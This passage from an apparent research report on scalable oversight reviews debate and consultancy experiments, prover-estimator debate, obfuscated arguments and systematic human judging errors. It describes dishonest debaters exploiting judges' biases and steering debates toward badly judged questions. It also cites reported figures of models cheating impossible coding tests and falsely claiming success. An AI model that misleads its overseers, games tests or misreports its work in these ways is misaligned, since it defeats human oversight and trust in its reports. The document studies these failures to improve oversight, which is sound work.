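*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of informing a judge. In a debate, two experts defend opposite answers. In a consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The questions were about science-fiction stories around 28,000 characters long. The experts could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short, verified quotations from it. The same 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as experts and judges. Everyone learned the right answer after each debate.

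Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Guessing would give 50%, and Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Debate therefore closed about 80% of the gap between guessing and that ceiling, while revealing on average only 3.5% of the story.

This is good evidence that people can use information someone else selects for them, at least when they already have the skill to interpret it. Working out why a character lied is an ordinary skill, and these judges practised it with feedback. They lacked only the text, and the latent-knowledge view predicts that telling people what the model knows will work in that situation.

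Even here, judges got about two dozen debates wrong. The researchers examined these and could assign more than one cause to each. In 46%, the honest expert had failed to present important evidence, so the judge was still missing information. But in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest expert had made, and in 29% the dishonest expert had exploited a false intuition. In these last two kinds of case, the judges had enough information, or nearly enough, to get the answer right but didn't use it.

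*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) made the same comparison with language models as the experts. Human judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy, however confident they had to be for the researchers to count their verdict. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. A few months earlier, Michael and colleagues had found no such advantage with GPT-4 as the expert. Judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% with consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations.

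### Giving everyone the same material

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asked whether the benefit would last when no text was withheld from the judge. They ran debates on nine sets of questions, with language models as both debaters and judges. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, the judge had the same material as the debaters. These six included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images.

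When the article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest did better with debate than when answering unaided. Giving judges the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. On the text questions, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. The weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, both did worse with debate than without it.

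The two kinds of task leave different errors to repair. When the judge can't see the article, most of the error is the difference between the fully informed rating $H^*$ and the actual rating $H$, and debaters can shrink it by passing on the right sentences. When the judge already has all the material, more of the error lies in $V - H^*$, the error that remains even when the judge is fully informed. Weaker gains on these tasks suggest that debate helps judges more by giving them facts than by making them more competent.

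There are reasons to doubt that inference. "Nothing hidden" means only that nobody withheld a document, and a judge who has never learned the relevant chemistry still lacks facts. The judges were also models, which may respond to arguments differently from people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates was less familiar to their judges because they had seen far more direct questions in training. If so, using debate moved the judges further from what they were trained on, which caused some of the disappointing results.

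### Judges who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with human judges. Its 507 participants judged claims about scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, received one of several kinds of help, and then chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

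A debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but judging from the percentages, there were only about 92 judges, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so judges who merely doubted their first answer and guessed would have seemed to improve too.

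The gain also doesn't show that debate repaired anyone's competence, because the debaters supplied some of the facts that participants plainly lacked, even though no document was hidden from them. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack. Language models that judged the same debates, and probably knew many of the facts already, had less to gain. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance.

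Confident answers were right more often in this experiment. When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61% of the final answers were right. Only 28% of the answers were given with at least 85% confidence, but 75% of those were right. Developers therefore have some reason to consider an evaluator's confidence, despite Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is a poor guide to skill.

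*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study, is harder to interpret. The researchers recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Sixty-eight took part in consultancies, and the researchers then selected 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. An advantage for debate could therefore come partly from the selection of better judges or from their earlier practice.

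### Twenty minutes with a search engine

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people without expertise can check an AI's answer by looking it up when they doubt it. They gave 106 UK freelancers 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language.

For every question, participants first estimated the chance that each answer was right. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave their final estimates. Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up to check that answer.

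The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them were right on 73% of the questions, and those without them on 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so someone who accepted all its answers without reading them would have done at least as well as people who spent about 16 hours checking them. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so a smaller benefit is possible.

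Participants' research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answers, on average, even when the answers were wrong, though it did so more when they were right. Many reasoned that an answer was probably correct if their search had turned up nothing against it. One wrote of having had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Finding no objection is good evidence only if you would have recognized one, and a novice reading about surgery may not recognize one.

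Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and favour information that fits what they already believe. The effect resembles human-side shift, since the participants worked on subjects they had never studied. But the experiment included no questions on familiar subjects for comparison, and people show confirmation bias on those too.

It also doesn't test disclosing what a model knows, because when GPT-4 answered wrongly, it may not have known the right answer. GPT-4 also wrote the suggestions for checking its answers. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

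In a preliminary experiment with only four questions per person, 192 people chatted freely with a model that scored 75% by itself. Those who only chatted scored 69%, and those who also read a short argument for each answer scored 73%. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adds that the paired arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Reading both arguments may therefore make people defer less to the model, even if their overall score stays below the model's.

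Deference may also explain why, in a well-known 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model beat both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that, on questions of general knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6). They suspect that people answered what they knew and accepted the model's word on everything else. That strategy raises the team's score, but it leaves the model's answers unchecked on questions people can't answer themselves, which are the ones that worry Dai. The strategy doesn't explain the gains on questions about long stories in the same study, where people had no knowledge of their own to use.

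Kenton and colleagues found a similar weakness in model judges. When a consultant chose which answer to defend, it convinced the judges about as easily when its choice was wrong as when it was right. Debate made the judges much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly more likely to reject a right one.

### Quotations help more than verdicts

If people defer to an AI's conclusion, it might be better to show them only its evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater given an answer and a persuasive explanation might always accept the answer, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, measured how much the form of help matters.

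The task was to decide whether a sentence from one of Gemini's replies was factually accurate. Over 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3%. Leaving those 280 to the majority vote raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

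The researchers then divided a pool of raters into ten groups and showed each group a different part of the fact-checker's work. The table gives individual accuracy on the same 280 sentences for some of these groups.

| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
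| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Worse than with no help |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations improved people's judgements when the fact-checker was right without making them worse when it was wrong. They raised overall accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. The full report was more persuasive, but it also persuaded people of errors. At the waterworks, this would favour showing the engineers the few pump readings that conflict with the chlorine sensor. Giving them forty thousand rows of data would probably have the same effect as the bare search results, and confidently telling them "the sensor is faulty" could mislead them whenever the AI was wrong.

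In a larger follow-up with the quotations, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and a majority vote was right on 84.5%. Much of the individual error must therefore have varied from person to person, unlike the shared errors that unfamiliarity tends to cause. With the assisted vote, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%, the highest in the study.

The advantage had disappeared when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences, and the full report with its confidence score now made people less accurate than they were unaided.

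This is the closest any of these experiments comes to separating information from experience, and it somewhat supports the view that inexperience was part of the original problem. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers didn't assign practice at random and the weaker raters may have dropped out. Practised raters may also have become better at searching, which would have given them more information as well as more skill.

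### When every fact is on the table

A moral dilemma usually states all the relevant facts, so there is nothing left to disclose. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers' verdicts on such dilemmas shifted with the order and wording of the cases about as much as other people's did.

It is sometimes reasonable for an earlier case to affect a later one, since a philosopher may notice a principle in the first and apply it to the second. But if the verdict depends on which case came first, it is hard to call either verdict the philosopher's settled view, and no further fact about the case would decide between them. The result counts against the hope that expertise and reflection widen the range of cases people judge reliably, at least for moral questions. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain it, since nobody shows philosophers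 that a past verdict was wrong. The result isn't evidence that unfamiliarity makes judgement worse, because philosophers know these dilemmas well.

Presentation also affects judgement on questions that have a right answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read a debate about a detective story and pick the culprit from two suspects. In most debates, one side's speeches were rewritten to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon, length or a logical fallacy. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect.

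The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models and swayed none in the opposite direction, so the figure covers only tricks that already seemed likely to work. The longer speeches also contained an extra argument, so style wasn't always the only change. Even so, people's verdicts changed while the evidence from the story stayed the same.

### Poor help or missing competence

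Someone who thinks information is the main problem can reply that these people never got decent help. The debaters in the 2026 experiment had three turns of at most 100 words. The freelancers had a list of suggestions that experts thought mostly useless. Raters did better with quotations than with any other form of help, so a bad result with one form doesn't rule out a good result with another.

This is a strong reply to Recchia and colleagues, who say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested. It is weaker against the debates in which Michael and colleagues found that the judge had overlooked a clear argument, though inattention is different from incompetence and can happen on any question. The reply also needs a limit, because if one can say of every mistake that a better explanation would have prevented it, no experiment could count against the view.

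One way to set a limit is to test the help on people who already have the competence. In the proposed experiment with two invented machines, each participant has practised judging designs for only one of the machines. The researcher could give everyone the same brief on each design, with all the relevant facts and no verdict. Suppose that practised participants then approve 5% of the bad designs. If unpractised participants also approve about 5%, they lacked only information. If they approve 25%, the brief was good enough for a competent reader, and the unpractised participants lacked something else. If both groups approve 25%, either the brief is poor or the designs are too hard for anyone, and the result doesn't measure the effect of practice.

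The defender could still blame the second outcome on the form of the help, because a practised reader can understand a terse brief that baffles a beginner. The researcher should therefore let the unpractised group ask the AI as many questions as they like, as long as it doesn't give them the verdict. If the difference disappears, the form of the help caused it. If it persists after the participants have run out of questions, it is human-side shift.

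However, the AI's explanations might start to include worked examples of earlier designs and how they turned out. Beginners would probably improve, but they would be getting practice with feedback. That practice would extend their range to cover the question, so their improvement wouldn't show that the question was already within it.

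## Can hard questions be broken into ones people judge reliably?

A city that can't wait for its engineers to gain experience with microbial films could break its question about a film into smaller ones they can already judge. The engineers can't reliably judge whether a film will keep the water safe through two winters, but they can read a temperature record, check how a laboratory ran a test, and do arithmetic. If the answer about the film follows from answers to questions that need only skills like these, they may not need the experience.

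Two methods of scalable oversight depend on breaking hard questions into easier ones. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to assistants, who can hand on smaller parts. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, explained the ideal version, called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021). In HCH, a good answer is the one a person would give with more thought and more resources. The tree of questions soon becomes too large for anyone to work through. If every question has ten subquestions, there are a million questions six levels down.

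Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, follows only one path through the tree. An AI called Alice answers the question and splits her answer into smaller claims. A second AI, Bob, picks the claim he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that one, and so on until a person can judge the remaining claim directly. Barnes argues that a single path can be trusted because a good opponent will attack a flaw if there is one, so if the path ends at a claim with no flaw, the judge can be confident in the whole tree.

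*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size doubles the number of bits. This saves a lot of human time, but it also makes the whole outcome depend on a few human judgements.

### The film in pieces

Suppose Alice says the film will keep the water safe through two winters, and supports this with three claims:

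- The incoming water never falls below 4°C.
- At 4°C, a film of full thickness removes harmful microbes fast enough.
- The film will be at full thickness when the second winter starts.

Bob challenges the third. Alice replies that a pilot plant measured its film in two successive autumns and found no thinning. Bob challenges the second measurement because the logbook shows that the plant closed in July of that year. An engineer can now reject Alice's argument just by reading a date, without knowing anything about films.

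But somebody also has to judge whether the three claims are enough. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, assume that all parties agree in advance on a rule for getting the big answer from the small ones, and that people can easily check the rule. An engineer from a chlorine plant may not know that tiny animals graze on microbial films. If grazing destroys this film, it could fail even though all three claims are true. Bob can bring up the animals if he knows about them, but judging how much they matter takes some feeling for how films behave. When the unfamiliar part of a problem is how its pieces fit together, splitting it up does not remove the human-side shift.

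### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob may also know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) retells her example, in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no actual factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If he faces ten equally likely intervals in each round, his chance of following the flaw through six rounds is one in a million.

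The judge could check any proposed factor by division, so she isn't at fault here, and neither AI knows the missing fact. At the waterworks, a model might predict from general patterns that the film will fail, while the written argument for the film has hundreds of plausible steps and neither debater can tell which one is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose naturally in early debate experiments. Irving later said in online comments that the experiments since then have been too underpowered to detect it. The gain in accuracy that Carro and colleagues found for human judges is therefore little reassurance about obfuscation.

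### Asking for estimates instead

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one part to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if his next estimates support her, and loses if they don't. In the last round, a person's answer determines his error.

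Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that her main claim is false and that each of the ten parts is 90% likely to be true. Whichever part she picks is probably true, so his estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument that a random challenge would have failed to refute nine times out of ten in the older kind of debate.

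Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a suitable argument. They also prove that for any dishonest strategy of hers, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers keeps her average reward low. Bob's computing power stays comparable only if Alice makes few claims at a time, because the bound on his effort contains a factor of $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims per round. This factor is about 1,500 for three claims and 11 billion for ten.

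The promise depends on several other assumptions.

| Assumption | At the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Alice knows the right answer to every claim she uses | A film that she merely suspects is safe won't win |
| She has an argument that small errors can't overturn | Many pilot plants, rather than one long calculation |
| Bob knows what Alice knows | Both are copies of one model, or very similar models |
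| People answer the final questions correctly | The engineer reads the logbook properly |

Irving explained the third in his comments. If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, she may find arguments that he can't defend against.

The second assumption is called stability. Suppose each smaller answer has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. An argument is $\rho$-stable if these errors have at most a $\rho\,\varepsilon$ chance of changing the main answer, however the errors are related. For example, suppose the city will accept films if most of 99 pilot studies support them. If 66 do, about a quarter of them (17) would have to be wrong to change the verdict, so $\rho$ is about 4. If only 50 do, a mistake in any one of them is enough, so $\rho$ is 50. If the argument needs all 99 studies to be right, $\rho$ is 99.

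If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses the debate even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest using software to check mathematical proofs, which are usually unstable because one bad step ruins them, and using debate for fuzzier claims.

The original 2025 version had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability through conditional probabilities, while the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each claim. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes commented that the technical work had impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. That seems right, since the protocol helps only where Alice has a stable argument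 that she fully understands, and nobody knows how many important questions have one.

### A simpler protocol and its limit

In Li and colleagues' protocol, after Alice splits a claim, Bob can either show that her argument is too easily overturned, in which case she loses, or pick one of her claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support films, but in fact most don't. At least 17 of her 66 must then be false, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If each study needs a similar argument of its own, and each part of that argument needs another, Bob has to pick a false claim at all three levels, which happens in about one debate in 64. After 300 debates, the chance that he has caught her at least once is about 99%. That takes 300 human judgements, while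 checking the whole tree would take 970,299.

Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the studies, not which of them are bad. The guarantee also holds for every question, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee holds on average over many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol that can only ask people for judgements can do much better. With a stability of $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, any such protocol needs roughly $\rho^d$ judgements to be reliable. Doing better would require something like the code that produces people's judgements, which they consider implausible for anyone to obtain.

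### When the people at the bottom are wrong

In these theorems, the true answer to a question at the bottom of the tree is by definition whatever the human judge says, so human-side shift cannot arise. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* explicitly lists "good human input" as something debate needs, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments.

In the tree of pilot studies, people could answer 99.5% of the bottom questions correctly and the verdict could still be wrong, if their mistakes fell in the worst places. Reversing the verdict takes 17 flipped studies. Flipping each study takes 17 errors one level down, and each of those errors takes 17 more at the bottom. That makes 4,913 wrong answers, or about 0.5% of the bottom questions.

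Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to build such mistakes into the theory. He models the human judge as a function

$$H : X \to \Delta Y$$

where $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ the set of answers, and $\Delta Y$ the set of probability distributions over answers. $H$ returns a distribution because people vary. Asked whether a logbook looks genuine, it might return 90% "yes" and 10% "no". Irving is concerned with systematic error, the kind that remains however many people one asks.

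He assumes that $H$ is wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from $\mu$, which describes how often each question comes up, and that nobody knows which questions those are.

Debate then gets an extra rule, under which Bob chooses a classifier before the argument starts. The classifier marks certain questions, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, as ones people get wrong. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes.

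Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case depends on three questions, he overwrites them and she loses. If it depends on a majority of 25 different questions, all answered in her favour, 15 of her answers remain and she wins. Irving concludes that with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives any $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors. Winning therefore shows that no set of mistakes within the limit could have produced the result, although people may still have answered some questions incorrectly. With limited computing power the result is less clear, since Bob can only mark sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

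A list of every question people get wrong would be far too long for Bob to write out. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. To find out whether a question is marked, anyone can ask Cliff and then reset him, which keeps his answers consistent. Drawing questions from $\mu$ and counting how many Cliff marks shows whether he is within the limit. This requires samples from $\mu$ but not the correct answers. Irving admits that Cliff would have to think out a great deal in advance.

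Wei Dai objected in the comments that Bob's allowance might be too generous. His analogy replaces the human judge with an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, Bob can overwrite every answer relevant to it, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all the oracle could give. Likewise, at the waterworks, if fewer than one in a thousand of the engineers' questions concern films, Bob can overwrite every answer about films, and Alice can win only with an argument made from other questions. That is arguably the right result for evaluators who have never run a film, but it would also exclude the answers about films from the few who have.

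### Questions that debaters learn to ask

Irving points out that his rule is misleading unless we specify whether $\mu$ is the natural question distribution or the one that trained debaters induce, because the two can be extremely different.

Suppose people are wrong on only 0.1% of natural questions. If trained debaters send 90% of their queries to that 0.1%, people will be wrong 90% of the time, even if their judgement on each question hasn't changed. The error rate rises because training has rewarded debaters for reaching questions where a mistake helps them win.

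Limiting how much more common any question can become also limits the damage. Let $e(x)$ be the chance that a person answers question $x$ wrongly, and let $\nu$ be the induced distribution. The average error on natural questions is at most $\varepsilon$. If no question is more than $k$ times as likely under $\nu$ as under $\mu$, then

$$\sum_x \nu(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; k\sum_x \mu(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; k\,\varepsilon$$

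With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1% and $k$ at 50, people are wrong at most 5% of the time. The 90% case requires a $k$ of at least 900, and from 1,000 upwards the bound no longer limits the error rate. The bound cannot be tightened, because debaters who make exactly the badly judged questions 50 times as common will reach 5%.

A limit on the KL divergence between the two distributions works in a similar way. Raising the share of badly judged questions from 0.1% to 5% requires a divergence of at least 0.15 nats. Raising it to 90% requires at least 5.9 nats, about as much as picking the best of a thousand samples produces. A developer who knew the natural distribution could penalize debaters for moving away from it, much as RLHF penalizes a policy for moving away from its base model.

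How useful this is depends on what the AI is for. If questions about films make up one in 100,000 of the engineers' usual questions and one in ten of those that come up in debates, $k$ is at least 10,000. If nobody has ever faced a question, as in Dai's game with its accidental inhabitants, the question's natural probability is zero and no value of $k$ covers it. A strict limit on $k$ keeps the debate within the evaluators' range, but then an argument about a new technology has to consist almost entirely of old questions.

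When the badly judged questions are unfamiliar, optimization is producing human-side shift in the same way it produces extremal Goodhart effects. This can happen even with an honest debater, because an honest argument about films also tends to raise questions about films.

### Where the value of ε comes from

Dai also asked how anyone could set $\varepsilon$. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer for comparison.

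Irving gave two replies. The first was that more resources, such as a team with more expertise and time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. Comparing the usual judges with such a team gives "some purchase on $\varepsilon$", provided one knows $\mu$, which is hard. The second was to choose $\varepsilon$ for usefulness, by raising it until debate stops making progress on the task developers care about and then lowering it a little. Irving said this "isn't amazing" but thought developers would have to set many safety parameters this way.

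The second reply doesn't really answer Dai. It finds how much human error the method can tolerate and still be useful, but people may make far more. The first reply works for a question like the logbook, and for films once someone has run them for a few winters. On a question outside everybody's range, the expert team may make the same mistake.

The expert team would be more useful for checking answers to questions from actual debates than for estimating $\varepsilon$ on natural questions. As Irving notes, developers always know the induced distribution, because they can read it from what the trained debaters do. They could draw 300 questions from these debates and have the team answer them. If the ordinary judges and the team never differed, the judges' rate of disagreement with the team would very probably be below 1%, and this estimate would not require $\mu$ or $k$. The developers would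 have to repeat the check as training changed the questions.

### Pieces that still need judgement

Writing about automated safety research in May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI doubted that splitting questions up would be enough for that work. In the plan they examine, AI agents research whether the next generation of agents is safe. People or agents then combine the results into an overall estimate of the chance that the new agents are scheming, meaning covertly pursuing an aim of their own.

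One obstacle is that some of the pieces will need the same kind of judgement as the whole question. For example, if an experiment used a model that researchers had deliberately trained to scheme, someone has to judge how much the results reveal about a system that might have learned to scheme by itself. That is a smaller question than whether that system is safe, but experts could still disagree about it, and a wrong answer would undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition helps whenever the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how often this is true in safety research.

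The other obstacle is combining the answers to the smaller questions. In their example, an agent produces ten papers that each give evidence that its successor isn't scheming. To add invented numbers, suppose each paper is certain to be reassuring if the successor is safe and has a one-in-three chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten reassuring papers reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000 if they are independent. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption common to all ten is false, in which case every paper would be reassuring whether or not the successor is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. The uncertainty stated in each paper may still be correct, and an engineer could check all ten without finding a mistake.

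Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols can't handle this. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* raises a related problem, though it is a post whose author doesn't work on debate and hadn't had the argument checked. The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate relied on independent pieces of evidence for its stability, and nobody can verify that the pieces are independent by asking the human judge.

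The corrected definition of stability does better here because it allows errors to be related in any way. If each of the 66 supportive pilot studies has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that errors change the verdict is less than one in a million when they are independent and about 20% when they are related in the worst way. A stable argument remains valid in both cases, but a judge who can't rule out shared errors should be much less confident. The definition also assumes an agreed rule for combining the studies, such as majority vote, and choosing that rule is much of the difficulty in making an overall safety estimate.

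An agent could instead select a few key papers for people to combine, but the result would then depend on which papers it chose. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a small number of new papers meant to capture what the whole collection found. The score is how well a separate agent can predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone. People would have less to check, though a shared false assumption could presumably carry over into the new papers.

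### Why errors in AI-written research escape notice

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes may be harder to spot in AI-written safety research than in human research. They don't sort these reasons by the four problems this report compares, and two of the reasons don't fit any of the four.

| Reason | Closest problem |
|---|---|
| Training for approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss | Goodhart effect |
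| Agents make mistakes unlike human ones | Human-side shift |
| Agents share weights, training methods and data, so their results are more correlated | None |
| There is more research to combine and review | None |
| Solutions may rely on arguments that people can't follow | Human-side shift or latent-knowledge gap, depending on why |

Their example of an unhuman mistake is an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The mistake is easy to correct once someone has seen it. But reviewers learned to check research by finding the mistakes people make, so they may not look for one that a person would be unlikely to make.

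Correlation and volume don't fit any of the four problems, because those concern the judgement of a single output. Ten papers can be misleading together even if evaluators judged each one correctly. Model distribution shift could cause correlated results, if the agents all generalize in the same wrong way, but combining those results wrongly is a separate mistake. Volume makes the correlations harder to trace, and the time pressure it puts on reviewers causes errors on familiar questions too.

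An argument that nobody can follow may reflect one of several problems. If it uses new concepts that a reviewer could master with practice and feedback, the problem is human-side shift. If it rests on patterns that the agent learned from vast amounts of data and can't put into words, the problem is closer to a latent-knowledge gap. If it is too complex for anyone, however experienced, the problem is an ordinary limit of human competence.

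Model distribution shift appears in the paper mainly as a risk of the alternative plan of training agents on tasks people can check and hoping the skill carries over, as in the easy-to-hard experiments. One reply to the paper's pessimism is that reinforcement learning on more and more checkable tasks will produce this transfer by itself, since models already write well although nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that writing is easy to judge even if it's hard to define, so people could train models on it directly. Models' skill at writing therefore isn't evidence that skills will transfer to tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

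Another reply is that human safety research also contains undetected errors and might be no better than AI-written research. Bowkis and colleagues agree about the errors. They argue that AI-written research will be worse, but they give no measured comparison. They do cite developers' figures for current models. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But they say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, so these figures are not evidence that reviewers miss them.

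Some of the five reasons could also help the reviewers. Agents that produce research easily can also easily repeat one another's experiments, which human scientists rarely have time to do. And once someone notices a mistake like the file name, a search can find it in every other project. Neither helps much with the ten papers, because agents that repeat the experiments would probably start from the same assumption.

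## Testing which problem is present and matching remedies to it

Suppose half the microbial films the city approves turn out to be bad. The city could retrain its reward model, give its engineers more information, teach them about films or choose from fewer drafts, but the failure rate alone doesn't show which of these would help. The city can find out by starting from the conditions in which its engineers judge best and changing one at a time.

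A researcher could do this with the two invented machines described earlier, since a new design for either machine is familiar to the group that practised on it and unfamiliar to the other group. Because she wrote the rules, she can also choose which facts to give the model that drafts the designs, and whether the participants learn them. The figures in this table are invented.

| Conditions | Approved designs that are bad | Change in points | What the change measures |
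|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar machine, one draft, full information | 4% | | |
| Unfamiliar machine, otherwise the same | 19% | +15 | Human-side shift |
| Unfamiliar machine, one draft, usual information | 25% | +6 | Latent-knowledge gap |
| The same, but best of 64 drafts by human rating | 41% | +16 | Goodhart effect |
| The same, but best of 64 by the reward model's score | 50% | +9 | The reward model's errors in predicting people |
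| The same, after retraining the reward model on the unfamiliar machine | 42% | −8 | Model distribution shift |

Participants given full information get every relevant fact the model has, in plain words and without a verdict. When a person or a system picks the best of 64 drafts, the chosen draft counts as approved. Before retraining, each group's reward model has been trained only on ratings of the machine that group practised on.

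Retraining removes 8 of the reward model's 9 points, so those 8 came from model distribution shift and the last point from ordinary error in predicting people. The researcher should also train another copy of the reward model on the same number of extra ratings for the familiar machine. If that copy improves too, some of the 8 points came from having too little data.

The share of approved designs that are bad depends on both how many bad designs the model writes and how well people judge them. If half the designs are bad and participants approve nine in ten of the good ones, the first three figures mean that they approve about 4%, 21% and 30% of the bad ones. If the model wrote four bad designs for every good one on the unfamiliar machine, the first figure would rise from 4% to 14% without anyone judging worse. Giving both groups the same designs rules out a difference caused by what the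 model wrote.

Small differences require large samples to detect. If the judgements were independent, detecting the 15 points of human-side shift four times out of five would take about 70 approved designs in each condition, and detecting the 6 points for missing information would take about 740. Detecting the effect of selection would take about 130 picks, each requiring 64 ratings unless the researcher reuses ratings.

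### Why the order matters

Missing information could be a larger problem than it appears in the table, where it looks like the smallest of the four. Suppose, for example, that when people choose the best of 64 drafts, giving them full information cuts the share of bad designs from 41% to 27%.

| | Full information | Usual information |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 19% | 25% |
| Best of 64 by human rating | 27% | 41% |

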